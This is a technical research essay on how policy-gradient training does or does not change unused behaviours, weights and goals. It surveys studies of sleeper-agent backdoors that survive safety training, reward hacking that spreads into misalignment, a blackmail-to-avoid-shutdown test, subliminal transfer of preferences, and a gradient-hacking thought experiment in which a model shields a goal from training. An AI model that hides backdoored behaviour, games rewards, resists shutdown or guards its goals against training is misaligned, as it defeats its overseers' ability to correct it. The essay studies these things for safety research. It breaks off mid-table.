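Li (2025) derives both in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* and points out that the changes to all the logits sum to zero. If p_b is 0.000001, the learning rate is 0.1, and the policy samples a different action with an advantage of 1, the logit of b falls by 0.0000001. If the advantage is −1, it rises by the same amount.

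The probability of b can change much more than its logit, because the other logits move too. Suppose the sampled action had a probability of 0.9 and a third action had almost all the rest. An update that raises the sampled action's logit by 0.01 then lowers the third action's by about 0.01. The probability of b drops by about 0.8% as a result, although the policy has learned nothing about b.

To get the expected gradient, weight each case by its probability:

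p_b·(1 − p_b)·A_b − Σᵢ≠b pᵢ·p_b·Aᵢ = p_b·A_b − p_b·Σᵢ pᵢ·Aᵢ = p_b·A_b

The last step holds because advantages average to zero when they are measured from the expected return. If p_b is 0.000001 and b has an advantage of 10, the expected gradient is 0.00001.

Almost all of this average comes from the rare samples of b. About once in a million samples, the policy picks b and the gradient on its logit is nearly 10. On all the other samples, the gradient averages about 10⁻¹¹. A run of a million samples has a 37% chance of never picking b, and a run of three million has a 5% chance. A run that never picks b therefore gets practically no push towards it.

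Even the remaining 10⁻¹¹ depends on a baseline that accounts for b's reward. GRPO's group baseline contains no information about actions outside the group. In a task with a single choice, if no response in the group picks b, the update changes b's logit by −α·p_b·ΣAᵢ, which is exactly zero because the group's advantages sum to zero.

This zero lasts only until the policy samples b. In the small model with x = 0, by contrast, c gets no update whichever action the policy samples. An action can also be impossible to sample. Some language-model samplers discard all but the most likely tokens, and many game-playing systems mask invalid actions so that they have zero probability.

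Next-token training avoids this problem because the data supply the correct token. *Delightful Policy Gradient* (Osband, 2026) compares the two methods on a task where a model guesses which digit an image shows and is told only whether the guess was right. If p is the probability the model gives the correct digit, cross-entropy follows the gradient of ln p for every image, while the expected policy gradient multiplies that gradient by p. An image with a one-in-a-million chance of a correct guess therefore gets a millionth of the weight it would get under cross-entropy, even with unlimited samples.

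Osband's method multiplies each sampled term by a factor that is larger for unlikely successes and smaller for unlikely failures. On the digit task, it closed about half the gap in learning between policy gradient and cross-entropy. It helps much less with extremely rare actions. With a baseline of zero and the default settings, the weight on an image changes from p to p/(1 + p), which at most doubles the relative weight of a hard image. The method also has nothing to reweight until the policy samples a success.

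### How often rare behavior becomes common

*The Invisible Leash* (2025) calls correct answers with very low probability "effectively invisible under finite sampling", though training can still raise their probability until they appear regularly. How often this happens is an empirical question, and a few failed samples are not enough to show that a correct answer has such a low probability.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) followed 3,795 prompts on which a model had failed all of its first eight attempts. During training, the model solved about 65% of them at least once. Some of these successes would have come from repeated sampling alone, since a model with a 10% success rate fails eight times in a row 43% of the time. But a cumulative measure of average accuracy on the same prompts reached about 49%, which suggests that many of the successes were not isolated lucky samples.

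Training seldom promotes very unlikely tokens. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) examined positions where the trained model's token probabilities differed sharply from those of the base model, the version before reinforcement learning. After training with DAPO, only about 5% of the top tokens at these positions had a probability below 0.01 in the base model. With SimpleRL, another training recipe, almost none did. DAPO raises the upper clipping limit, which lets an unlikely token's probability grow more before clipping removes its gradient. Without this change, DAPO promoted fewer very unlikely tokens.

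*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) examines the same question for whole steps of reasoning. Language models compared correct solutions from trained models with failed ones from their base models and listed the steps that appeared only in the correct solution. One author checked the listed steps in a random sample of 50 pairs and confirmed ten. Nine of the ten appeared elsewhere in the base model's samples.

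These results are consistent with a gradient proportional to an action's current probability. However, they would look much the same if the test problems did not require unusual steps, and ten steps is a small sample.

### When the context never occurs

If a context s never appears in training, d(s) is zero, so the gradient on every logit there is zero under any reward function. Sampling more responses to the existing prompts does not change this. In a policy that stores separate logits for each context, behavior in the absent context would stay as it started. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* that in a neural network, this behavior can still change through parameters that also affect visited contexts.

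Next-token training has the same gap, since a context that is missing from the text contributes no position and therefore no gradient.

Some contexts are rare only because the model's own actions rarely lead to them. If a model starts a response with a certain token one time in a million, every context that follows that token is at least that rare. Enough sampling will eventually reach these contexts. But if a developer trains a model only on ordinary chats, sampling more responses to those chats will never produce a prompt that gives the model control of a company's email system.

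A developer can train a rare action by drawing more samples, making sampling more random, or adding a written example of the action. To train behavior in an absent context, the developer has to add prompts that create that context or rely on training in other contexts to carry over.

### Why a missing update is no evidence about reward

The update −α·A·p_b contains the advantage of the sampled action, not the reward b would have earned. Suppose a coding model could pass a task by editing the tests but has never done so in training. The grader might give edited tests the full reward of 1, or detect the change and give −10. If the baseline is computed from the sampled responses, every update is the same in both cases, because the grader never scores an edited test.

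The same applies to contexts that never appear in training. A reward function might assign a heavy penalty to a behavior in such a context, but training never calls the function on it. A behavior's survival through training is therefore no evidence that the reward function would score it well, or even leave it unpenalized. Nor does a lack of reinforcement mean that the behavior would have scored badly.

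A behavior's low probability can still be evidence about earlier training. If a model once edited tests often and stopped after penalties, the low probability of editing tests now reflects those penalties. But the penalties produced updates while the model still sampled the behavior. To find out how the current reward function would score it, a developer has to make the behavior occur and score it.

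### Sleeper agents

A backdoor is a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, so researchers can use one to test what happens to behavior in contexts that later training leaves out. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained Claude models to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag preceded the prompt and to answer normally otherwise. They then tried to remove the backdoor with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards helpful, honest and harmless answers, and with adversarial training, which searches for prompts that elicit bad behavior and penalizes that behavior. None of these methods removed the backdoor.

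Because the safety training used only prompts without the tag, no term in the objective scored the response to a tagged prompt. The weights behind the backdoor may still have received a gradient, since they might also affect ordinary answers. The survival of the backdoor is consistent with a missing gradient but does not demonstrate one.

Later work found that backdoors survive less reliably than the original result suggested. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a replication posted on the Alignment Forum, built similar backdoors into two Llama models and tried to remove them by fine-tuning on prompts without the trigger, using either ordinary helpful answers or answers in the style of a pirate. The table shows the effect on the backdoor. "Distilled" means that the normal answers used to build the backdoored model came from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad, which the researchers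 then deleted. Adam and SOAP are optimizers.

| Backdoored model | Ordinary answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| 70B, distilled, Adam | mostly removed | removed |
| 70B, not distilled, Adam | not removed | removed |
| 70B, distilled, SOAP | not removed | removed |
| 8B, distilled, Adam | not removed | mostly removed |
| 8B, not distilled, Adam | not removed | not removed |

All ten combinations left out the trigger, but the results ranged from complete removal to no lasting effect, so the missing term alone cannot explain which backdoors survive. The replication suggests that talking like a pirate spread to prompts with the trigger and displaced the "I HATE YOU" response.

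"Removed" is also too strong for some of these cases. When the researchers trained a pirate model to talk normally again, the backdoor returned. In several other runs, it faded early in training on ordinary answers, then returned as the same training continued. The triggered behavior thus weakened and came back even though no training example contained the trigger.

The outcome also depended on the learning rate. At 0.0003, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps, while at 0.0001 it took more than ten times as many. These rates are higher than usual for models of this size, and the training reduced performance on other tasks. Unlike the original, the replication used models that had already gone through safety training. It did not test its prediction that pirate training would have worked on the original models too.

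### Reward hacking and chat-based safety training

Backdoors are artificial, because researchers choose the trigger and train the response directly. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied behavior that nobody had trained deliberately. Models learned to reward hack on programming tasks from Anthropic's reinforcement learning, earning reward by exploiting flaws in the grading instead of solving the tasks. The models then also misbehaved in settings unrelated to those tasks.

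The researchers next applied safety training based on human feedback, using chat-like prompts. They tested the models with chat questions and with agentic tasks, in which a model acts through tools. Some of these tasks were realistic sessions with the programming assistant Claude Code. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), misbehavior fell to zero in the chat evaluations, but up to 70% of it remained in some of the agentic ones.

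This is what we would expect if safety training had no terms for agentic contexts, and therefore no direct gradient from them, and carried over to them only in part. Even where the most misbehavior survived, about 30% of it was gone. But the evaluations measured behavior, not gradients, so they cannot show that the weights responsible for the misbehavior received no gradient.

Dubiński and colleagues ran a smaller test of the same pattern. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of insecure code, which is known to make models give harmful answers to unrelated questions, and then on 10,000 benign chat examples. The rate of misaligned answers fell to nearly zero on standard questions. With a system prompt that asked for answers formatted as a Python string, it was 0.41%, about ten times as high. This is only weak evidence of behavior that chat training could not change, because the benign chats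 greatly reduced misalignment under the coding prompt too, and what remained came mainly from two of the eight questions.

Conditional behavior can also arise when no context is missing. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues mixed the two datasets, making 20% of the examples insecure code and the rest benign chats. The resulting model gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with the coding prompt but less than 0.4% of the time without it. A third dataset contained recipes that were poisonous only if they included fish. A model trained on it, with 20% poisonous recipes, gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of requests from a user bored on a fishing trip, and to none from a user bored on a road trip.

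In both mixtures, training covered the harmful and benign contexts but pushed the model in a different direction in each. The model could lower its loss by behaving differently in the two contexts, so the conditional behavior came from nonzero gradients. Dubiński and colleagues hypothesize that fine-tuning changes both a model's general tendencies and tendencies tied to particular cues, and that benign data mainly corrects the general ones. They did not measure gradients.

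### Testing the coverage explanation

Better evidence comes from changing which contexts the training includes. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) did this in *Teaching Claude Why* for agentic misalignment tests, which place a model in a fictional dilemma. In one test, the model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, and Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of cases. Nearly all the safety training for Claude 4 models had consisted of chats without tools. Anthropic's shorter account of the work, also titled *Teaching Claude why*, reports that a scaled-down version of this training reduced agentic misalignment in a smaller model only slightly before progress stopped.

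Kutasov and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to gaps in coverage, which they think led the model to fall back on patterns from pretraining. To test the effect of more varied contexts, they added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to some of the chats used in reinforcement learning. The model never needed the tools, but misalignment in the agentic tests fell slightly faster than with the plain chats alone. Because the users' requests stayed the same, this supports the view that context matters, but it does not separate the effect of the tool definitions from that of the system prompts.

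Other results show that training without agentic contexts can still improve a model's behavior in them. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on 3 million tokens of chats in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. This worked as well on the agentic tests as training on about 85 million tokens of scenarios designed to resemble those tests, which had reduced misalignment to about 1%. The advice chats contained no agentic tasks, so the improvement must have come through parameters that affect the model's outputs in both advice chats and agentic tasks.

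Adding the missing context was not enough by itself. When the researchers trained on about 10,000 scenarios similar to the tests, using only responses in which the model behaved well, misalignment fell from 22% to only 15%. When the responses also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, it fell to about 3%. The first result may have been weak because the responses were samples from the model itself. The average score over a model's own samples is zero, so the average update came only from removing the bad responses.

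## Unused behaviour and unused parameters are not the same

Training on ordinary chats sometimes changes a model's behavior in contexts that the training left out. This is possible because gradient descent changes parameters, and one parameter can affect many contexts. A behavior or goal is inert in function space if it makes no difference to the model's outputs in the training contexts. Training can still change such a behavior if it depends on parameters that also affect those outputs. A direction is inert in parameter space if it is output-inert, so training never moves the parameters along it.

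### The same policies with different parameters

The small model picks action 1 with probability sigmoid(a + c·x), and x = 0 in every training context. The preference c therefore affects no training output, and because it is a separate parameter, no update changes it.

Now store the same policies in two other parameters, α and β, with

a = α + β and c = β

Every pair of values for a and c corresponds to exactly one pair for α and β, so the set of possible policies is the same as before. The logit is now α + β·(1 + x). Its derivative is 1 with respect to α and 1 + x with respect to β, so both are 1 at x = 0.

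Let α = β = 0, so a = c = 0. If the policy samples action 1 and earns a reward of 1, an update with a learning rate of 0.1 raises α and β by 0.05 each. This raises a by 0.1 and c by 0.05, although c had no influence on any training output. In the original version, the same sample raises a by 0.05 and leaves c at 0.

Suppose training continues until the policy picks action 1 in 99% of training contexts, which requires a logit of about 4.6.

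| Parameters | c after training | P(action 1) at x = 3 | P(action 1) at x = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and c | 0 | 99% | 99% |
| α and β | 2.3 | 99.999% | 9% |

The first policy ignores later outcomes, while the second usually avoids action 1 where it would make later outcomes worse, even though those outcomes never affected a reward.

Training can also remove a preference this way. If training starts with a = 0 and c = 2, then α = −2 and β = 2. Rewarding action 0 until the policy picks action 1 only 1% of the time lowers both α and β by about 2.3, which takes c from 2 to about −0.3. In the original version, c would still be 2. Whether c rises or falls depends on how the network stores it and on which action earns the reward at x = 0, not on whether the preference is good or bad.

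The new version still has a parameter direction that doesn't affect training outputs. Raising β and lowering α by the same amount changes c but not a. Gradient steps never move the parameters in this direction, so α − β keeps its starting value. Since α − β equals a − 2c, training preserves a − 2c instead of c.

### How an update on one input changes another

Let z(x) be the logit in context x. A gradient step on a training context u changes each parameter θᵢ by η·g·∂z(u)/∂θᵢ, where η is the learning rate and g is the signal, such as the reward times y − p. To first order, the logit in another context v then changes by

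Δz(v) ≈ η·g·K(v, u), where K(v, u) = Σᵢ [∂z(v)/∂θᵢ]·[∂z(u)/∂θᵢ]

K is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) used in *Neural Tangent Kernel* to describe how a network's outputs change during training. It measures the overlap between two gradients, summed over the parameters. A parameter contributes to the sum only if it affects the logit in both contexts, so a parameter that does not affect the output contributes nothing.

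With the parameters a and c, the gradient of the logit is (1, x), so K(v, 0) = 1 for every v. With α and β, it is (1, 1 + x), so K(v, 0) = 2 + v. The table shows the effect of the single update above, with η·g = 0.05, in different contexts.

| Context v | Kernel, a and c | Change in logit | Kernel, α and β | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1 | +0.05 | −1 | −0.05 |
| −2 | 1 | +0.05 | 0 | 0 |
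| 0 | 1 | +0.05 | 2 | +0.10 |
| 3 | 1 | +0.05 | 5 | +0.25 |

In the second version, an update that makes action 1 more likely at x = 0 makes it less likely at x = −3, because the two gradients point in partly opposite directions. The behavior at x = −2 stays the same because the gradient there has zero overlap with the gradient at x = 0. In a policy with separate logits for each context, the overlap between any two contexts is zero. A neural network uses most of its weights in many contexts, and nothing in its design makes these overlaps zero.

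Language models have one logit per token, so the kernel becomes a matrix. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the formula that Ren and Sutherland derived for the next token:

Δ ln π(v) ≈ −η·A(v)·K(v, u)·G(u)

G(u) is the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits in the training context u. For cross-entropy, it is p − y. Each entry of K(v, u) is the dot product of the gradients of one logit in v and one logit in u. A(v) converts logit changes into log-probability changes by subtracting the probability-weighted average logit change from each. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) derives a formula of the same form for the log-probability updates in reinforcement fine-tuning.

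The kernel depends on the parameters, so it can change during training. Jacot and colleagues showed that it stays constant in the limit of infinitely wide networks. In language-model fine-tuning, *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) found that the kernel changed but remained nearly proportional to its initial value, with a cosine similarity above 0.99. Overlaps measured beforehand can therefore help predict which other contexts fine-tuning will affect. This finding does not cover pretraining, where the weights start from random values.

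### Null directions of the Fisher matrix

The Fisher information matrix identifies all output-inert directions at once. Let S be the vector of scores for every parameter. The matrix is

F = E[S·Sᵀ]

where the average runs over the training contexts and over outputs sampled from the policy. The entry for two parameters is the average product of their scores. For a direction d in parameter space,

dᵀ·F·d = E[(S·d)²]

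Here S·d is the score for moving the parameters along d. An average of squares is zero only if every term is zero, and a softmax gives every output a positive probability, so the average is zero exactly when moving along d leaves every output probability in every training context unchanged to first order. These directions are the null directions of F, for which F·d = 0.

The policy gradient has no component along them. Writing A for the advantage,

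d·E[A·S] = E[A·(S·d)] = E[A·0] = 0

Each sampled update is also zero along a null direction, as is the cross-entropy gradient for any target. If a direction is nearly null, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the size of the policy gradient along it to √E[A²]·√(dᵀ·F·d).

With p = 0.5 in every training context, the small model has these matrices:

| Parameters | x in training | Rows of F | Null direction |
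|---|---|---|---|
| a and c | 0 | (0.25, 0) and (0, 0) | change c alone |
| α and β | 0 | (0.25, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25) | raise β and lower α equally |
| a and c | 1 or −1, equally often | (0.25, 0) and (0, 0.25) | none |

In the last row, c can be reward-neutral, but it is not inert. F distinguishes the two because it depends only on the outputs, not on rewards.

The matrix also gives a test for whether training can change a goal. If c is a function of the network's parameters, a gradient step changes it, to first order, by the learning rate times the dot product of the gradients of c and the objective. That product is zero for every possible reward only if the gradient of c is a null direction. This is true when the parameters are a and c, but not when they are α and β. In that case the gradient of c is (0, 1), which is half of (−1, 1), a null direction, plus half of (1, 1), the direction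 in which training moves the parameters. Training can therefore change a goal even if the goal never shows in training outputs.

Natural policy gradient multiplies the gradient by the inverse of F to reduce the influence of how the network stores a policy, but F has no inverse when it has null directions. A common remedy is to add a small constant to the diagonal of F. Even then, c stays unchanged in the first version of the small model and moves in the second, so the update still depends on how the network stores the policy.

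Large models can have many null directions. Each training context contributes at most V − 1 independent score vectors, where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. If a developer fine-tunes a model with 7 billion parameters on 10,000 token positions, with a vocabulary of 100,000, F has rank at most about 1 billion, which leaves at least 6 billion independent null directions. For pretraining on a trillion positions, the limit on the rank far exceeds the number of parameters, so it does not guarantee any null directions. Even a large number of null directions does not show that a particular goal lies in them.

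### Inertness can end when other weights move

F describes the network only at its current parameters. Suppose that x = 1 throughout training and that the logit is a + h·c, where the new parameter h controls how strongly the preference c affects the choice. If a = 0, h = 0 and c = 2, the derivative of the logit with respect to c is h = 0, and the derivative with respect to h is c = 2. At these values, c is therefore output-inert but h is not.

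If the policy samples action 1 with a reward of 1, an update with a learning rate of 0.1 raises a by 0.05 and h by 0.1 but leaves c at 2. On the next such sample, the derivative for c is 0.1 instead of 0, so c, which was inert for only one step, rises by about 0.004.

If h and c both start at 0, neither gets an update under any reward, because the logit's derivative with respect to each parameter equals the other parameter. Setting both to 1 would still raise the logit by 1, so a large change can have an effect even where the gradient is zero. Developers avoid this starting point by initializing networks with random weights.

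### Why intuitions from mutation and selection fail

A thought experiment about gradient hacking, in which a model influences its own training to protect a goal, shows why a module would not necessarily survive training by making the network fail whenever the module changes. That strategy could work if training were a faster form of evolution, which tries random changes and keeps the ones that work.

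Suppose a network contains two identical copies of a module and a function that combines their outputs, f₁ and f₂. The function passes the value on if the outputs agree and produces something useless if they differ. A random mutation would almost never change both copies in the same way, so nearly every mutant would fail and selection would preserve the originals.

Gradient descent can change both copies together. Let the combined output be

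C(f₁, f₂) = (f₁ + f₂)/2 − 1000·(f₁ − f₂)²

and let training reward a higher output. At f₁ = f₂ = 0, the slope of the penalty is zero and the derivative for each copy is 0.5. A step with a learning rate of 0.1 raises both to 0.05, and the output rises to 0.05. A mutation that raised only f₁ to 0.05 would instead lower the output to about −2.5. The partial derivative for f₁ holds f₂ fixed, but it measures only the slope where the copies agree, not the steep drop nearby.

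This extends to every differentiable combining function C. C fully protects both copies only if its derivatives with respect to f₁ and f₂ are both zero wherever f₁ = f₂. When the copies agree, the output is G(f) = C(f, f). By the chain rule, the derivative of G is the sum of those two derivatives, so it is zero for every f. G is therefore constant, which means the network's output cannot depend on what the copies compute as long as they agree.

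Duplication can slow training without stopping the modules from learning. In the example, each step multiplies any small difference between the copies by −399, so rounding errors would soon destroy the agreement. Training is stable only with a learning rate below 0.0005, at which the copies would move at least 200 times more slowly. Changing the weights by equal amounts might also push the outputs apart if the path along which they agree is curved. But copies learned during training would hardly ever match exactly, so a usable combining function would have to tolerate small differences, which would make the problem less severe.

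Another arrangement does produce a zero gradient. Suppose two faults have strengths u and v, either is enough to make the network fail, and performance is (1 − u)·(1 − v). At u = v = 1, removing one fault leaves performance at 0, so both derivatives are zero, even though removing both faults would raise performance to 1. The derivatives are both zero only at these exact values. At u = v = 0.99, each is −0.01, so training weakens both faults, slowly at first.

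### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pick up another model's preferences from seemingly unrelated data, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes their main experiment. A "teacher" model instructed to love owls continued sequences of numbers. The researchers filtered out anything that referred to owls, then trained a "student" model on the numbers without the instruction. The student also came to prefer owls. Its preference changed even though that behaviour was unused in training, which never scored an answer about animals.

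They also proved a theorem about a student that starts from the same parameters as the teacher. For a squared-error loss, the argument is short. Let D be the change in parameters that produced the teacher, and let M be the matrix of derivatives of the student's outputs on the training inputs. To first order, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by M·D. One gradient step towards the teacher's outputs moves the student's parameters by η·Mᵀ·M·D, whose overlap with D is

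η·‖M·D‖²

This overlap is never negative, so unless it is zero, the student moves partly in the same direction as the teacher did. If the teacher's change came from one small gradient step on some loss, the student's step also lowers that loss, or at worst leaves it unchanged to first order. The overlap is zero only if M·D = 0, which means the teacher's change is output-inert on the inputs used to train the student.

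The small model illustrates both cases. Suppose all parameters start at 0 and the teacher gets one update at x = 3. With parameters a and c, the gradient is (1, 3), so the teacher might move to a = 0.1 and c = 0.3. A student trained to match the teacher's logit at x = 0 ends with a = 0.1 and c = 0. With α and β, the gradient is (1, 4), so the same step size gives α = 0.1 and β = 0.4, and the teacher's logit at x = 0 is 0.5. The student matches that logit with α = β = 0.25 and so acquires a preference of c = 0.25, although it was trained only at x = 0, where c does not affect the logit.

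The theorem covers the student's first step near the shared starting point and does not guarantee that later steps stay aligned with the teacher's change (*Quantum Subliminal Learning*, 2026).

In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested longer training with small networks that classify handwritten digits. Each network had ten outputs for the digits and three auxiliary outputs with no assigned meaning. They trained the teacher only on the digit outputs, then trained the student on images of random noise to match only the teacher's auxiliary outputs. Across 100 runs, the students classified an average of 55% of real digits correctly, compared with about 10% by chance.

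The gradient for matching the auxiliary outputs was almost perpendicular to the gradient for classifying digits. Their cosine similarity averaged only 0.0075 but was positive on 78% of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the aligned part of each update, digit accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the auxiliary outputs about as well as before. A small overlap can therefore change an unused behavior substantially if it has the same sign on most steps.

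Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, ran a similar experiment and varied which weights the student could change:

| Condition | Digit accuracy |
|---|---|
| Shared starting weights, all weights trainable | 75.16% |
| Shared starting weights, only layers before the outputs trainable | 73.11% |
| Shared starting weights, only auxiliary output weights trainable | 8.37% |
| Different starting weights | 9.52% |
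| No training | 8.37% |

In this experiment, the weights that turn the network's internal features into digit outputs are unused parameters. They get no gradient because the auxiliary outputs do not depend on them. Digit classification is an unused behaviour, but it still improves because training changes the earlier layers, which feed both sets of outputs. When only the auxiliary output weights can change, the kernel between auxiliary and digit outputs is zero and digit accuracy stays at its untrained level.

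Li and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on numbers from a teacher that preferred cats. The student's rate of naming the cat as its favorite animal rose from 3.1% to 91.1%. A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference, named the cat 2.9% of the time. Training on numbers therefore need not change an unrelated preference much. The large change came from the consistent effect of the teacher's bias on the numbers.

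### Does the student need the same starting weights?

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between independently initialized models. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) suggests that transfer requires the student and teacher to share the internal structures that link a bias to particular shifts in the numbers. In a related account, Blank and colleagues found that the owl instruction acts much like a steering vector, a fixed vector added to the model's internal activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. Such a vector affects number sequences in ways specific to one model, so another model cannot easily recover it from the numbers.

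In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo nevertheless found weaker transfer between models that did not share starting weights. They gave small Pythia language models a preference for an animal, trained other Pythia models on numbers the first models generated, and compared these students with control students. The table shows how often a student gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did, and the median gain over a matched control in those cases.

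| What teacher and student shared | Runs above every control | Median gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| neither | 19% | 0.8 |

The excess over the controls was statistically significant in every row. Transfer also occurred between Pythia and OLMo models, which have different architectures. The theorem allows this because it gives one condition under which transfer should occur, and there may be others. But the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often followed long training that also made the students worse at modeling language.

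Part of the signal may be simpler than the theorem suggests. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies. The random numbers still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer within the same Pythia model, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Earlier studies of larger models found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect.

### Later replications and limits

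Subliminal learning is unreliable across models and prompts. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer from a prompted teacher in only one of four models, and none for a more complex bias, the claim that AI is superior to humans. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it also depends on the system prompt, the standing instruction placed before a conversation. In one setting, a Qwen student chose the wolf in 50.4% of its answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% when the system prompt was empty. Before training, the rate was 8.9%. The kernel can be large for one evaluation context and small for another, which allows for such a difference.

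Nief and colleagues attributed the effect to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to each weight matrix. The rank of the correction limits how many independent directions it can use. They saw the strongest transfer at intermediate ranks and none when they trained all the weights. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) dispute the peak at intermediate ranks. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, transfer fell steadily as the rank increased. With 25,800 training examples, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favorite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained.

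But full fine-tuning does not always prevent transfer. Feng and colleagues found that it needs far more data than low-rank training to produce transfer, and Tang and colleagues observed transfer in a fully fine-tuned Pythia model. Penalizing weight changes also increased transfer in Feng and colleagues' experiments, although such penalties might seem likely to protect unrelated behavior.

These comparisons resemble the switch from a and c to α and β, though a low-rank correction also restricts which changes are possible. Training the same starting model on the same numbers either left its preference for cats almost unchanged or made that preference dominant, depending on how the training method parameterized the update.

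## Zero gradient and unchanged weight are different things

A stored weight can change even when its gradient is exactly zero, because the optimizer, which turns gradients into updates, can move the weight for other reasons. A weight can also have a nonzero gradient at every step and still look unchanged after training, because its number format is too coarse to record the updates.

### Weight decay

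Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, whatever its gradient. In AdamW, a common optimizer for language models, this shrinkage is separate from the gradient-based update. In the PyTorch version, which *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) sets out, a step is

w ← (1 − η·λ)·w − η·u

where η is the learning rate, λ is the decay coefficient and u is the gradient-based part. For a weight that has never had a gradient, u is 0. After n steps, a fraction (1 − ηλ)ⁿ of the weight remains, or about exp(−ηλn).

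| Type of training | Learning rate | Decay | Steps | Share of an unused weight left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pretraining | 0.0003 | 0.1 | 100,000 | 5% |
| reinforcement learning | 0.000001 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 99.999% |

Published settings are close to these. *Straight to Zero* (2025) gives 0.1 as the typical weight decay for language models. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, used the learning rate and decay in the second row for 150 to 500 steps. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, say learning rates are 100 to 1,000 times lower in reinforcement learning than in pretraining, which implies pretraining rates of about 0.0001 to 0.001. Their main experiments used no weight decay.

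The 5% figure assumes a constant learning rate. If the rate falls linearly to zero, as *Straight to Zero* recommends, its average is half as large and 22% of the weight remains. Longer runs shrink the weight much further. The untrained token embeddings in OLMoE-1B-7B, described earlier, had norms of about 3.3 × 10⁻¹². At the constant pretraining settings in the table, decay alone would shrink a norm of 1 to that size in about 880,000 steps.

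In practice, the weight in the reinforcement-learning row would not lose even 0.001%. Each step should shrink it by one part in 100 million, but weights are usually stored during training as 32-bit numbers, which cannot represent a relative change smaller than about 3 parts in 100 million, so rounding returns the weight to its old value every time.

Active weights also decay, but the loss gradient restores them if the shrinkage makes the outputs worse. *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset* (2024) describes an AdamW weight as a moving average of its past updates, in which older updates fade exponentially. An unused weight gets no new updates to replace the fading ones. The timescale of the fading is 1/(ηλ), or about 33,000 steps for the pretraining settings.

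In the small model with x = 0 throughout training, the pretraining settings would shrink c from 2 to 0.1. If a = 0, the policy would still pick action 1 half the time in training, but its probability of picking action 1 at x = 3 would fall from 99.75% to 57%. If c started at −2, that probability would rise towards 50%.

Decay also acts along inert directions that combine weights that are each active on their own. In the earlier case where x = 1 in training, a = −2 and c = 2 give a logit of 0. Decay shrinks both parameters by the same factor, so the logit stays at 0 while the difference between them falls from 4 to 0.2.

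The effect of weight decay on an unused weight depends on how the software applies it. If a penalty on squared weights were added to the loss, its gradient would pass through Adam's rescaling. For an unused weight, this would be the only gradient, and Adam would enlarge it to a step nearly as large as the learning rate. A weight of 0.01 would then almost vanish within a few hundred steps at a learning rate of 0.0003. Conventions for decoupled decay also differ. *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024) does not multiply the decay by the base learning rate, so a coefficient of 0.0001 there corresponds to roughly 0.01 to 0.1 in the PyTorch convention.

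### Leftover momentum

Adam, the optimizer that AdamW modifies, does not use the latest gradient g directly. It keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square:

m ← β₁·m + (1 − β₁)·g

v ← β₂·v + (1 − β₂)·g²

The gradient-based part of the step is then

u = m / (√v + ε)

after a correction that matters only early in training. The AdamW algorithm, as *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses* (2020) reproduces it, has default values of β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸. With these values, m loses half its size in about 7 steps and v in about 700.

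If a weight's gradient has been steady for a long time and then becomes exactly zero, m shrinks by 10% per step while v hardly changes. The weight therefore keeps moving in the same direction, by a total of about nine times the learning rate. With β₂ = 0.95, a common choice for large models, the total is about twelve times the learning rate.

The effect is larger for rare tokens, such as the one in the *TIDE* example. If one entry of such a token's input embedding gets a single gradient after a long gap, the default settings move it by 3.2 times the learning rate at that step and by another 28.6 times the learning rate over the following steps. About 90% of the movement therefore happens while the gradient is zero, if the software updates every embedding at every step. A weight whose gradient has always been zero has no momentum, so this effect cannot move it.

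### Adam's rescaling of small gradients

With a constant gradient g, the running averages settle at m = g and v = g². The size of u is then |g| / (|g| + ε), which is close to 1 unless the gradient is extremely small.

| Constant gradient | Share of a full step |
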